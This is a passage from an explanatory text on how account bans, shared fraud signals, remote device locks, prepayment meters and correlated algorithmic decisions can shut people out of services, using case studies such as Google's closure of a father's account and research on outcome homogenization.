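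The pressure is different before a default, when the possibility of losing a job offer can make people pay their debts. After the state bans, people with credit scores well above average became 1.1 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a debt, according to Corbae and Glover, probably because they no longer had to worry about an employer seeing it. The pressure had worked like a threat, but on Wertheimer's account it was not coercive because people owed the money. It had the least effect on people with low scores.

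## What else is lost when a platform bans someone?

A platform ban can close off many options at once, whereas a bad credit record closes them off one at a time, as each lender, employer or landlord looks at it. A Google account may hold someone's email, photos and documents, and also serve as their login for other websites, as 9to5Google's *Google locked parent's account over medical photos of their child* points out. Apps and films bought with an account normally stay tied to it. Some customers also get their phone service from Google or control their heating through the same account.

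### Photographs for a doctor

In February 2021 Mark, a father in San Francisco, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen and painful. He took photos with his Android phone to track the problem, and the phone automatically copied them to Google's servers. His wife then called their health care provider, and a nurse asked for photos before a video appointment. Two days after Mark took the photos, Google disabled his account for "harmful content". The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) gives only his first name.

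Google automatically checks files against known images of child sexual abuse and, since 2018, has also used an AI model to recognise new ones. The AI model flagged Mark's photos. Under Google's procedure, an employee would review such photos before the company locked the account and reported the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American body that passes such reports to the police. Human review therefore did not prevent the mistake. The reporter, who saw the photos, thought it understandable that Google had flagged them, but a photo alone does not show why a parent took it.

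Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, including those of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company. Many of his accounts elsewhere required a security code as well as a password, so getting into one of them looked roughly like this:

password AND (code sent by phone OR code sent by email)

Google provided both Mark's phone service and his email address, so neither could serve as a backup for the other. Karin had the same problem when the app and the shop card both depended on her bank. Her bank could not tell what else she used her login for, but Google ran Mark's email, phone and photo storage itself and could have foreseen most of what he would lose.

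The police searched Mark's Google data and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had tried to contact him, but his phone number and email address no longer worked, so he learned of the investigation from a letter in December. By then Google had rejected one appeal without explaining why. Mark appealed again with the police report, but Google still refused to restore the account.

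Google later told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos. They had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video, but thought it sounded like a private family moment with his wife and son. Google applies its own rules as well as the law, so the police finding did not oblige it to restore the account. But the lack of a visible rash is weak evidence against a parent when a nurse has asked the family for pictures.

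That same week, a father in Houston lost his account in the same way while he was buying a house. His mortgage broker was suspicious of his new email address until an estate agent vouched for him. The police cleared him too. According to the reporter's later comment in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*, neither father ever got his account back, though one recovered some data that Google had given to the police.

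Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts in 2021 for breaking its rules on child sexual abuse material. The parents' cases do not show how many of these closures were mistaken, because they became public only after the parents spoke out. Publicity may also affect the outcome. A mother in Colorado lost her account after her nine-year-old uploaded a video of himself dancing naked. She got it back four months later, after the newspaper contacted Google, according to a follow-up article quoted in *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023).

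Google now says it may issue a warning or restrict some of its products instead of disabling the whole account, and that it will review an appeal up to twice. If Google had blocked only Mark's photo storage, he would have kept his phone number and email address, and with them his access to other companies' services.

### When the account is the job

An Uber driver or Deliveroo courier cannot work without an account. *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that platforms treat many of these workers as independent contractors, yet use software to assign their work, set their pay and suspend them, often without effective recourse. Many have little money to fall back on. In a survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, Human Rights Watch (2025) found median pay of $5.12 an hour after expenses and benefits, though the sample does not represent all platform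 workers.

Estimates of how often companies reverse a removal differ widely. In New York, a civil rights group analysed nearly 350 survey responses from drivers whom Uber or Lyft had removed. Khafagy (2025), in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*, reports that 70% of those removed by Uber and 76% of those removed by Lyft got no warning. Nearly all tried to appeal, but more than 90% were still locked out. The Independent Drivers Guild, a workers' organisation partly funded by Uber, says it got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in 2024, or 90% of the cases it opened.

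Both figures could be accurate. Suppose 1,000 drivers appeal and 900 are working again within a week. A survey of drivers who still need help would mostly reach the other 100, so it would show almost no successful appeals. The taxi drivers' alliance that collected the responses was campaigning for a new law, so drivers with unresolved cases had more reason to answer. The Guild counts only the cases it opened, which may leave out drivers with weaker claims or who never asked it for help.

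Uber says fewer than 2% of its New York drivers were permanently removed in the first half of 2025, mostly for fraud or safety incidents. This figure excludes drivers who lost some income before being reinstated. If the Guild's 90% is right, the companies often remove drivers they are willing to take back. Some of these drivers may only have needed to replace an expired document, so a reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong.

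A reversal also doesn't automatically repay the lost wages. WageIndicator, a foundation that collects data on pay, describes an Uber Eats courier who worked overtime elsewhere to earn 70% of his previous income. He eventually got his account back, but his appeal took several months. Uber said it resolved 99% of appeals within three days.

Courts have examined whether anyone at the company really made the decision. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a case about drivers the company had removed for suspected fraud, finding that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Australia has gone further, and since February 2025 a workplace tribunal there can restore a worker's access after an unfair removal.

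From 28 July 2026, New York's new law bars Uber and Lyft from removing drivers without just cause, according to Documented's *City Council Passes New Taxi Worker, Security Worker, and Street Vendor Safeguards* (2026). The companies must ordinarily give advance notice, but they can act immediately in cases of fraud, account sharing or alleged egregious misconduct such as violence (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 276*, 2024). These exceptions protect passengers, but a driver falsely accused of assault can lose their account before anyone has checked the accusation.

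### How a ban reaches other companies

Platforms share several kinds of information, and not all of it identifies a person. The most common is a hash, a digital fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Companies can compare hashes without sending one another the file. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009, can match an image even after someone has altered it slightly.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a hash database for terrorist and violent extremist material. It contained about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). If one member adds the hash of an attacker's video, another can detect the same video when a user uploads it, then decide what to do under its own rules. Members had left feedback on only about 2% of the hashes. Most of that feedback agreed with the labels, but it is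 weak evidence of the accuracy of the other 98%.

Similar databases exist for child abuse images. Staff at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, look at every image before adding its hash, according to its *All-time hash data*. This makes mistakes less likely than when companies share an AI model's unchecked predictions. A wrong hash could still cause several companies to remove the same harmless file, but it would affect only people who had that file.

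Lantern goes further by letting companies share information about accounts. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in 2023 to fight child sexual exploitation, and 31 companies had joined by the end of 2025. The shared information, known as signals, can include a person's name, date of birth or contact details, according to BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights.

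| System | What companies share | Must the receiving company act? |
|---|---|---|
| GIFCT database | Hashes of terrorist material, with no user data | No, each company decides |
| Child abuse hash lists | Hashes of known images and videos | A match alone does not require a ban, but American companies must report apparent abuse material they discover |
| Lantern | Web addresses, hashes, keywords and account details | No, it must review the signal and find a breach of its own rules |

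Account information made up only 0.7% of the signals that companies shared through Lantern in 2025 (6,941 of 983,602), according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. But it made up 96% of the signals about grooming, where an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them. Grooming often happens through conversation, so there may be no known image to match.

Signals from social networks can also affect access to money. In a trial that ran until mid-2025, technology companies shared 1,935 signals with payment firms, which opened 108 investigations, according to the Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern*. The payment firms did not investigate most signals, which suggests they did not treat each one as an order to close an account. In a separate case, signals from Meta led Block, the owner of Cash App, to close 18 accounts suspected of involvement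 in buying or selling abuse images.

Lantern did not exist when Google closed Mark's account. If Google made the same mistake now and shared his email address through Lantern, a payment firm that followed Lantern's rules would find no breach on its own service and leave his account open. This protects him only if the firm has the time and staff to check. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) warns that smaller platforms are less able to do this, and that users may get no explanation or way to challenge the result. Lantern's main measures of success are the numbers of accounts, files and web addresses that companies act against, not the number of those decisions they later reverse.

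The ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft also share information about people. In 2021 they agreed to tell each other about drivers they had removed for the most serious offences, such as sexual assault. These reports protect passengers from offenders who would otherwise switch apps, but a driver reported by mistake could lose both jobs.

### Why platforms remove people and share signals

The companies' strongest argument is that an abuser who loses one account can go on harming children with another. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent NCMEC more than two million reports of child sexual exploitation in the third quarter of 2025, including over 486,000 about inappropriate interactions with children, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. A report doesn't prove a crime, and some can be mistakes like the one about Mark, but even a modest share of true cases would mean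 a great many children at risk.

One Lantern case shows how companies can help each other by sharing information that neither has in full. Meta used signals from Twitch, a livestreaming service, to find the Facebook account of a man suspected of coercing boys into making sexual images. He also appeared to be using an Instagram account in which he posed as a teenage girl. Police in Britain later arrested him, and the children's football academy where he was a head coach removed him from its website.

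Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion did not want companies to stop sharing. One thought that not using these systems probably posed greater human rights risks than using them. That is plausible for child abuse, where a missed signal can leave a child with an abuser. But that risk doesn't justify refusing to correct a mistake after the police have cleared someone, because the company can restore that person's account and still detect abuse by others.

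### What banned people do next

Most research on deplatforming is about social media, where people can often find somewhere else to post. Organisations can move too, though they sometimes lose a lot of income. After WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables in late 2010, Amazon stopped hosting its website, and PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing its donations. The site stayed online through other hosts, but WikiLeaks said in 2011 that the payment blockade had cost it 95% of its revenue.

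After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with the American right, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler was offline for about a month. In *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) used panels that recorded what people did on their computers and phones to compare changes among active Parler users with changes in a comparison group. The shutdown raised the chance that a Parler user would visit another fringe network on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 points on phones. Parler users' total activity on fringe networks did not fall.

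However, moving does not always preserve a community. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) followed two communities that moved to their own websites after restrictions on Reddit, a large discussion site. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. In one, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, signs of hostility and radicalisation increased among the users who stayed with the community.

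*Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali, Saeed and colleagues, 2021) matched accounts suspended from Twitter or Reddit with accounts on Gab, a network with looser rules. These users became more active and more toxic on Gab, but their potential audience shrank. The study leaves out anyone who stopped posting or moved elsewhere, so it cannot show what share of banned people find a new platform.

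These studies are good evidence that losing one social network rarely silences people completely. We can learn much less from them about someone like Mark, who did not need a new place to post. He could get another email address and phone number, but no other company could give him the photos stored only in his Google account. A driver who moves to a new app can still earn money but may have to start again without years of good ratings. People who post can replace an account more easily than an audience, and even a permanent ban may end if the rules change. In October 2025 YouTube began offering some people with lifetime bans a way to return, particularly those who had broken rules it had since dropped, according to Bloomberg's *YouTubers Banned Over Covid, Election Misinfo May Soon Return* (2025).

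By the three tests, Mark suffered serious hardship, but he still had acceptable ways to communicate. If both Uber and Lyft remove a driver who has a car loan to repay and no other work, that driver may be worse off than Mark and have no acceptable options, although either company could restore some income by reversing its decision. This is domination without direction if neither company wants anything from the driver.

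## Can delivery services, cars and appliances enforce another system's decision?

A driver who loses access to both Uber and Lyft still has a car. If the driver then misses a loan payment, the lender may be able to enforce the debt by stopping the car from starting, without sending anyone to tow it away.

A device can stop working because a lender or energy supplier installed equipment to collect a debt, or only because it depends on an account that a company has suspended. The most worrying possibility is a device that somebody has set to respond to an unrelated decision, such as a heating system that shuts down because a bank suspects the owner of fraud.

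### Cars and phones that lenders can lock

A starter interrupter is a unit that a dealer wires into a car's ignition before selling the car on credit. When the company collecting the loan sends a signal, the unit breaks the circuit and the engine will not start. Many American car lenders require these devices, according to the CFPB, the country's consumer finance regulator.

The best-documented case is USASF Servicing, which collected loans for a chain of car dealerships in the south-eastern United States. According to the complaint in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023), the car beeped for ten seconds whenever the driver turned it on or off during the first four days after a missed payment, and USASF disabled it on the fifth day unless the borrower had promised to pay. USASF normally waited until a borrower was 60 days late before repossessing a car, so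 disabling the car took away the borrower's use of it almost two months earlier.

USASF admitted that it had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times and wrongly sounded warnings more than 71,000 times. In at least 5,200 of those shutdowns, the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. USASF blamed programming errors, communication failures between systems and human mistakes. It also charged customers twice for insurance at least 34,000 times, and some of them fell behind as a result and had their cars repossessed. USASF went bankrupt and never answered the complaint. In November 2024 a court ordered it to pay a $10 million penalty and $32.6 million in relief to customers, according to CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC*.

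Even a correct shutdown can be dangerous. In 2014 The New York Times described a mother in Las Vegas who was three days behind on her payments and could not start her van to take her feverish child to hospital. State rules vary. California requires dealers who lend to their own customers to give warning before disabling a car and to allow at least 24 hours of emergency use afterwards. That would cover the trip to hospital but not the mother's journey to work the following week.

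Lenders lock phones in much the same way, using software that the borrower cannot remove. India has adopted detailed rules for this, which take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the directions issued by the Reserve Bank of India (2026), a bank may restrict a phone, tablet or laptop only to recover the loan that paid for it, and only in stages:

| How late the loan is | What the bank may restrict |
|---|---|
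| Less than 30 days | Nothing |
| 30 to 60 days | Some functions, but not outgoing calls |
| More than 60 days | Everything the loan agreement lists, except essential functions |

Incoming calls, text messages and the emergency button always count as essential. Once the borrower pays, the bank has an hour to lift the restrictions, and it owes 250 rupees for each hour of delay it causes. The terms are more favorable to lenders than the spring draft, which would have made them wait 90 days, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes To Lock Loan Financed Phones In case Of Default* (2026).

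The Indian rules also forbid restrictions that stop borrowers from working. A delivery courier needs maps, mobile data and outgoing calls, so this could protect most of the functions a lender might want to switch off. But the rules do not name payment apps among the essential functions. A lock that disables the app a borrower uses to pay bills could make the debt harder to repay.

### Meters switched to prepayment

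A British smart meter can run in two modes. In credit mode, the household pays for energy after using it. In prepayment mode, the meter cuts off the supply when the credit runs out, apart from allowances like the emergency credit that kept Karin's heating on until Thursday. The supplier can change the mode remotely, but it needs a court warrant to enter a home and replace an older meter against the household's wishes.

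Citizens Advice's *Millions left in the cold and dark* estimates that 600,000 people had to move to prepayment in 2022 because they could not afford their bills. It is harder to tell how many of these moves suppliers made remotely. Figures in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy* show that suppliers remotely switched 65,565 electricity meters to prepayment in 2019, nearly twice as many as they replaced on warrant visits. But the remote total includes switches unrelated to debt.

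Suppliers already had to check that prepayment was safe and practical for the customer. After press reports about the conduct of British Gas contractors, all suppliers paused forced installations and remote switches to prepayment in early 2023 while Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, investigated. Ofgem's *Market compliance review* (2026) found 1,925 cases in which a customer should not have been on prepayment, about 1.3% of more than 150,000 accounts. In one example, a customer who had to top up with cash could not get to a shop because of mobility problems.

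The rate was much higher at British Gas, which Ofgem investigated separately. Outside auditors examined a random sample of 383 cases, covering warrants and remote switches over five years. In 40 of them, or 10.4%, the customer was on a prepayment meter when it was not safe and practical, according to Ofgem's *Decision to close investigation into British Gas prepayment meter practices* (2026). The usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of

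0.104 ± 1.96 × √(0.104 × 0.896 / 383) ≈ 0.104 ± 0.031

Across all 202,617 cases, that would be about 15,000 to 27,000 unsafe ones. British Gas may have been worse than its competitors, but the two figures also come from different methods. The 1.3% figure comes from a reassessment of customers' accounts after Ofgem raised its concerns with the suppliers, while the British Gas figure comes from an external audit of a random sample.

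Some of the failures made it harder for customers to get their supply back. When suppliers could not reach a customer before a remote switch, some set a high default rate for repaying the debt. This could leave the customer unable to afford a top-up, and those who never got in touch kept the high rate. From 2023, British Gas also required customers who already owed it for emergency support to share their bank data before they could get more. Ofgem found that this broke the rules. Someone in Karin's position, locked out of her internet bank, might have been unable to share the data and so unable to get more support.

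Smart meters could have helped suppliers find people without heating, since they record when a customer's credit runs out. But British Gas monitored smart meters in the same way as traditional ones, and made contact at most four times a year with customers who had run out of credit. In May 2026 it agreed to pay £20 million into a redress fund and write off up to £70 million of vulnerable customers' debt, according to Ofgem.

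Suppliers that meet Ofgem's conditions may now force prepayment on customers again, and the first restarted in January 2024. Under Ofgem's *Prepayment meters consumer guidance*, they must first try to contact the customer at least ten times and visit the home. They may not switch certain households, including those with a child under two, someone who depends on powered medical equipment, or a person aged 75 or over without other support. When suppliers switch a meter remotely, they must provide £30 of credit per meter, or an equivalent period without disconnection, so that the heating does not go off at once.

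### The argument for lending against a device

Lenders argue that remote locks let them lend to people they would otherwise refuse. Suppose that a lender has no other costs and gets nothing back from borrowers who default. If a share *p* of borrowers default, the interest rate at which the lender breaks even is

r = p / (1 − p)

If 30% of borrowers default, the lender has to charge 43% interest. If a lock reduces defaults to 11%, the lender can charge 12%. Some borrowers who couldn't afford the first loan could afford the second.

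An experiment in Uganda supports this argument. In *Digital Collateral* (2024), the economists Paul Gertler, Brett Green and Catherine Wolfram studied school-fee loans to families with home solar power systems. For some of the loans, the lender could lock the power system until the family paid. Securing loans this way reduced defaults by 19 percentage points. About two-thirds of the reduction came from the pressure to repay, and the rest from differences in who took the loans. Access to the secured loans also raised school enrolment, with no sign that it harmed the families' finances.

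The result may not apply to every device. A family without electric light can still earn money, but a driver without a car may not be able to, so locking the car could cause the default it is meant to prevent. The experiment also provides little evidence on whether a dealer with few competitors would pass the savings on to borrowers.

Energy suppliers make a similar case. British water companies, which have no comparable way to collect debts, lose about 3% of their revenue to unpaid bills, compared with about 1.5% for energy suppliers, according to Ofgem's *Involuntary Prepayment Meter (PPM)* (2023). Other customers eventually pay for these losses. Ofgem expected its new limits on forced prepayment to cost £4 to £16 per household a year, but estimated that the benefits, mainly from fewer people going without energy, would be at least twice that. It also argued that a complete ban would lead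 suppliers to send bailiffs much more often, which could be worse for people in debt.

A starter interrupter meets the three tests for directed coercion if the borrower has no other way to get to work. The lender wants payment, and it can restore the car by sending a signal. By Wertheimer's moral baseline, a borrower who agreed to the device and then missed a payment is not obviously worse off than they ought to be, but a borrower whose car USASF disabled by mistake plainly is.

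### A complaint from a delivery driver

An Amazon driver delivered a package to Brandon Jackson, a Microsoft engineer, on 24 May 2023. The next day Jackson could not use his Echo Show, a screen with the Alexa voice assistant. When he called Amazon, an executive told him that the driver had reported hearing racist remarks from his doorbell. Jackson said nobody had been at home. Footage appeared to show that the driver had misheard the doorbell's automatic greeting, "Excuse me, can I help you?"

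Jackson sent Amazon the video, but he did not get his account back until 31 May. Amazon later told Fox Business that he had not acted inappropriately (*Amazon customer claims company locked him out of smart home devices*).

Jackson lost voice control through his Echo devices, but most of his other devices kept working because he ran the software for them himself, and the doorbell was a different company's product. Cuthbertson (2023), in *Man locked out of smart home for a week*, reported that Jackson could not interact with any of his smart devices, and Jackson himself had written of "a house full of unresponsive devices". In a clarification quoted in Techdirt's *Misunderstanding Locks Amazon User Out Of ‘Smart’ Home Voice Control* (2023), he explained that he had been describing what an average user would experience, and that his own system had been fine. None of these reports mentions a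 door, light or heater that failed.

In the notation of the account access graph, Jackson's control of his home looked like this:

(Amazon account AND Echo) OR own software

Few people have the second option, though many could still use an ordinary wall switch. Jackson suggested that Amazon could instead have stopped his deliveries during its investigation. That would have protected drivers without affecting anything inside his home. Judge Prost's Alexa stopped responding for the same technical reason as Jackson's, although in her case Amazon was obeying American sanctions.

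### Scores for orders and returns

Amazon acted on a complaint from its own driver, but many shops and delivery services judge customers by scores they buy from outside companies. When somebody places an order, the shop sends details such as the address, card and device to a fraud-scoring company like Sift, which returns a score almost immediately. The shop sets its own threshold for cancelling orders. Sift learns from fraud reported by its many clients, so the shops' decisions are correlated, and a report from one can affect how another treats the same customer.

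Customers can see some of the data collected about them. In 2019 Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, asked Sift for her file and received more than 400 pages, including years of food delivery orders and her messages to Airbnb hosts. But a customer cannot tell from such a file which entry made a shop cancel an order.

Another American company, The Retail Equation, helps shops decide whether to accept returned goods. A shop assistant scans the customer's identity card, and the software recommends accepting the return, warning the customer or refusing the return. In 2018 The Wall Street Journal reported that Best Buy, an electronics chain, had barred a man from making returns for a year after he brought back three phone cases. Customers can ask The Retail Equation for a copy of their return history.

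Outsiders know little about how accurate these scores are. Shops, like banks, seldom learn which refusals were mistaken, because the honest customers they refuse usually shop elsewhere. Most people whose grocery order is cancelled can go to the shop, but someone who cannot leave home may go without food if several delivery services rely on the same score.

### Devices that respond to an unrelated decision

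On a hot Tuesday in August 2022, about 22,000 Xcel Energy customers in Colorado could not change their thermostats for several hours. One man's was stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), and some customers reported temperatures of up to 88°F (31°C) at home, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. The 22,000 customers had joined a voluntary scheme that paid them $100 at enrolment and $25 a year to let Xcel adjust their thermostats when demand for electricity was high.

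This was the first time in the scheme's six years that customers could not override the adjustments. 9NEWS reported that Xcel's terms allowed this in rare emergencies, though the man with the stuck thermostat had not known. Xcel now advertises that customers can "opt out of any event, any time", which would prevent a repeat if it includes emergencies. Xcel was responding to a power shortage and had made no judgement about any of these customers, but the episode shows that a company can lock thousands of home thermostats at once.

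The solar loans in Uganda come closer to using a device to enforce an unrelated decision. The lender could turn off a family's electricity over a debt for school fees, although the family had agreed to this when it took the loan. In China, some local courts have had phone companies replace a listed debtor's ringing tone with a message telling callers about the unpaid debt. The phone still works, but the message helps enforce a judgment unrelated to phones.

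In each of these examples, an institution deliberately linked a debt to a device. A car that won't start because of a bank's fraud marker, or heating that goes off because of a poor returns score, is still only a fear. India's ban on locking a phone over an unrelated loan does not show that banks were doing so. The complaints behind the wider rules were about harassment and abusive language, according to ThePrint's *RBI bars banks from disabling mobile devices of defaulting borrowers* (2026). But a starter interrupter works the same way whatever the reason for the signal, so only contracts and laws like India's keep lenders from using one to collect a different debt.

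## Do similar models refuse the same people?

Contracts and laws can stop a lender from locking a car to collect an unrelated debt, but they do little when two banks that share no information refuse the same customer because they use similar software. If Karin's bank closes her account, the next bank she tries may score her with a model trained on similar data, or even one from the same supplier.

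*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where one disease can ruin a region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened the term to include systems that are merely similar, for example because their developers used the same training data.

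### Measuring how often everyone refuses the same person

Bommasani and colleagues also named the harm that they feared from monoculture. Outcome homogenization is the extent to which every decision-maker refuses the same individuals. They measure it as a ratio:

homogenization = share of people whom everyone refuses / share expected if refusals were independent

Suppose three firms each refuse 10% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, we would expect all three to refuse the same 0.1% of applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three in fact refuse the same 2%, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 0.02 / 0.001 = 20. Chance alone would produce a ratio of about 1.

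The highest possible ratio depends on how often the firms refuse people. If three firms each refuse 10% of applicants, at most 10% can be refused by all three, so the ratio can't exceed 100. If each refuses half, it can't exceed 4. The ratio therefore means little without the refusal rates, because two industries can have very different ratios even if the firms within each refuse exactly the same people.

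A high ratio also doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Three lenders may all be right to refuse a person with no income.

### Shared data and shared models

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data makes models fail the same people. They counted a wrong prediction, not a refusal, as a failure. They trained several models on data about either the same people or different people from the same source. One experiment used the records of 1,000 German borrowers, and another used American census surveys to predict people's employment, income and health insurance.

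Models trained on data from the same people usually had a higher ratio than other models, although their average error rates were almost the same. The ratio was consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for racial bias could miss a person whom every model fails.

Sharing a model had less predictable effects. Developers often start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and adapt it to their own task. In a test of recognising earrings and necklaces in celebrity photos, systems built on the same foundation model failed the same people less often than systems trained from scratch. Bommasani and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suspect that the foundation model's wider training kept the systems from learning quirks of the celebrity photos.

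The ratio also depended on how developers adapted the foundation model. It was higher when they trained only a simple classifier on top of the unchanged model than when they adjusted the whole model. Knowing that two banks built on the same foundation model is therefore not enough to predict how often they will refuse the same customers.

### Commercial systems

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for the same pattern in products already on sale. They used 11 datasets to compare systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others, with three competing systems for each of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, reading emotions in faces and judging whether a text was positive or negative.

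On one set of spoken digits, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings. All three failed on 12.9%, about 4.9 times as many. Across the 11 datasets, the published error rates give ratios from about 3 to more than 200, with the largest where all three systems were very accurate.

Improving one system did little for the people whom all the systems failed. When a system improved from one year to the next, cases that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of its earlier mistakes but, on average, only 10% of its corrections. On one set of reviews, Amazon's system corrected 78 mistakes that both competitors also made, but it added 78 new ones of the same kind.

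One explanation is that some cases are hard for any system, just as every bank may struggle to verify a customer with unusual documents. Toups and colleagues found that the systems were more likely to all fail on a face when human labellers disagreed about it, but they also all failed on some faces that people found easy. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly three and a half times as hard as average.

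People also make the same mistakes. On 656 photos of skin conditions, two dermatologists tended to succeed and fail on the same photos even more than two AI models did. But the models' shared failures depended on skin colour. The two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest, than they would have if their errors were independent. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin colour. Replacing software with people would therefore not necessarily reduce the number of patients whom everyone misdiagnoses, though it might change which patients are affected.

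### Language models

Banks and employers that choose AI models from different companies may still refuse the same people. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which probably explains part of the gap.

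Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will be common to all of them. A person misjudged by one model would then gain less by trying a company that uses a different one.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, the share without any interview would have been

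0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003

or 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the firms had used one model, they would have interviewed the same quarter, leaving 75% with nothing. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but far less than independent decisions would have. Some of the excluded applicants may also have been unsuitable for the job.

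### What happens to job applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real decisions. The researchers obtained about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used software from one supplier, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. A model for each position compared their play with that of current employees, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". The researchers think employers very probably rejected applicants with these scores without a person considering them.

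Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. The software turned down 41.8% of applications on average, so if its decisions had been independent, roughly 3% (0.418⁴) would have received none. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% received none, again more than expected by chance. Most people applied only once, so these figures cover a minority of applicants.

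Similar models were only part of the cause. The supplier stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application in that period, much as a shared flag would. Some employers also used exactly the same model, so a person who applied to two of them in that period would get the same score from both.

Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. This suggests that a single supplier makes companies' decisions more correlated than they are in a mixed market. But the experimenters made their fictitious applicants about equally attractive, whereas real applicants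 differ in ability, and some would do badly under any method. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the supplier's effect.

When 495 of the supplier's models scored a random sample of 939 applicants, even the least successful person received 52 recommendations. But people apply for only a handful of jobs. In a simulation where people also applied to positions that shared applicants with those they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

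*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examined why language models agree about applicants. Ten models from different developers were given pairs of invented applicants and asked which one to interview. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other person. The models excluded 5.6% of applicants before post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, and 17.3% afterwards. If each model had decided by an independent coin toss, they would have excluded about 1%.

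Most of the increase came from models getting better at matching qualifications to the job, which is what an employer wants. But age also mattered. The finished models excluded 20.1% of applicants whose graduation year suggested they were over 45, compared with 14.5% of those who seemed to be under 35. These were fairly small models reading short profiles instead of full résumés, so the percentages may not apply to the software that employers use. The models also had to reject one applicant in each pair, and the other got the interview.

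### How a better model can lead to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that using a more accurate algorithm does not always improve decisions when others use it too. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own judgement or a more accurate shared algorithm.

Suppose one candidate is far better than the rest. Each firm's own interviewers rank this person first 60% of the time and near the bottom otherwise. The algorithm ranks the person first 80% of the time. If both firms rely on interviews, the chance that one of them hires the best candidate is

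1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

If both use the algorithm, the chance is only 0.80, because the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake. Neither firm gains by going back to interviews on its own, however. Each has a 40% chance of getting the best candidate while both use the algorithm, and a firm that switched would have

½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36

or 36%. Both firms therefore keep the algorithm, although each would have a 42% chance if they both gave it up.

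Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that however accurate the firms' own judgement is, some better algorithm can create this trap. Their proof assumes, roughly, that an independent second opinion is worth having and that a firm does better when its competitor chooses less well. The loss may be modest, as it is here, but it falls on the firms as well as on the candidates they overlook.

### Is exclusion from a whole sector a separate wrong?

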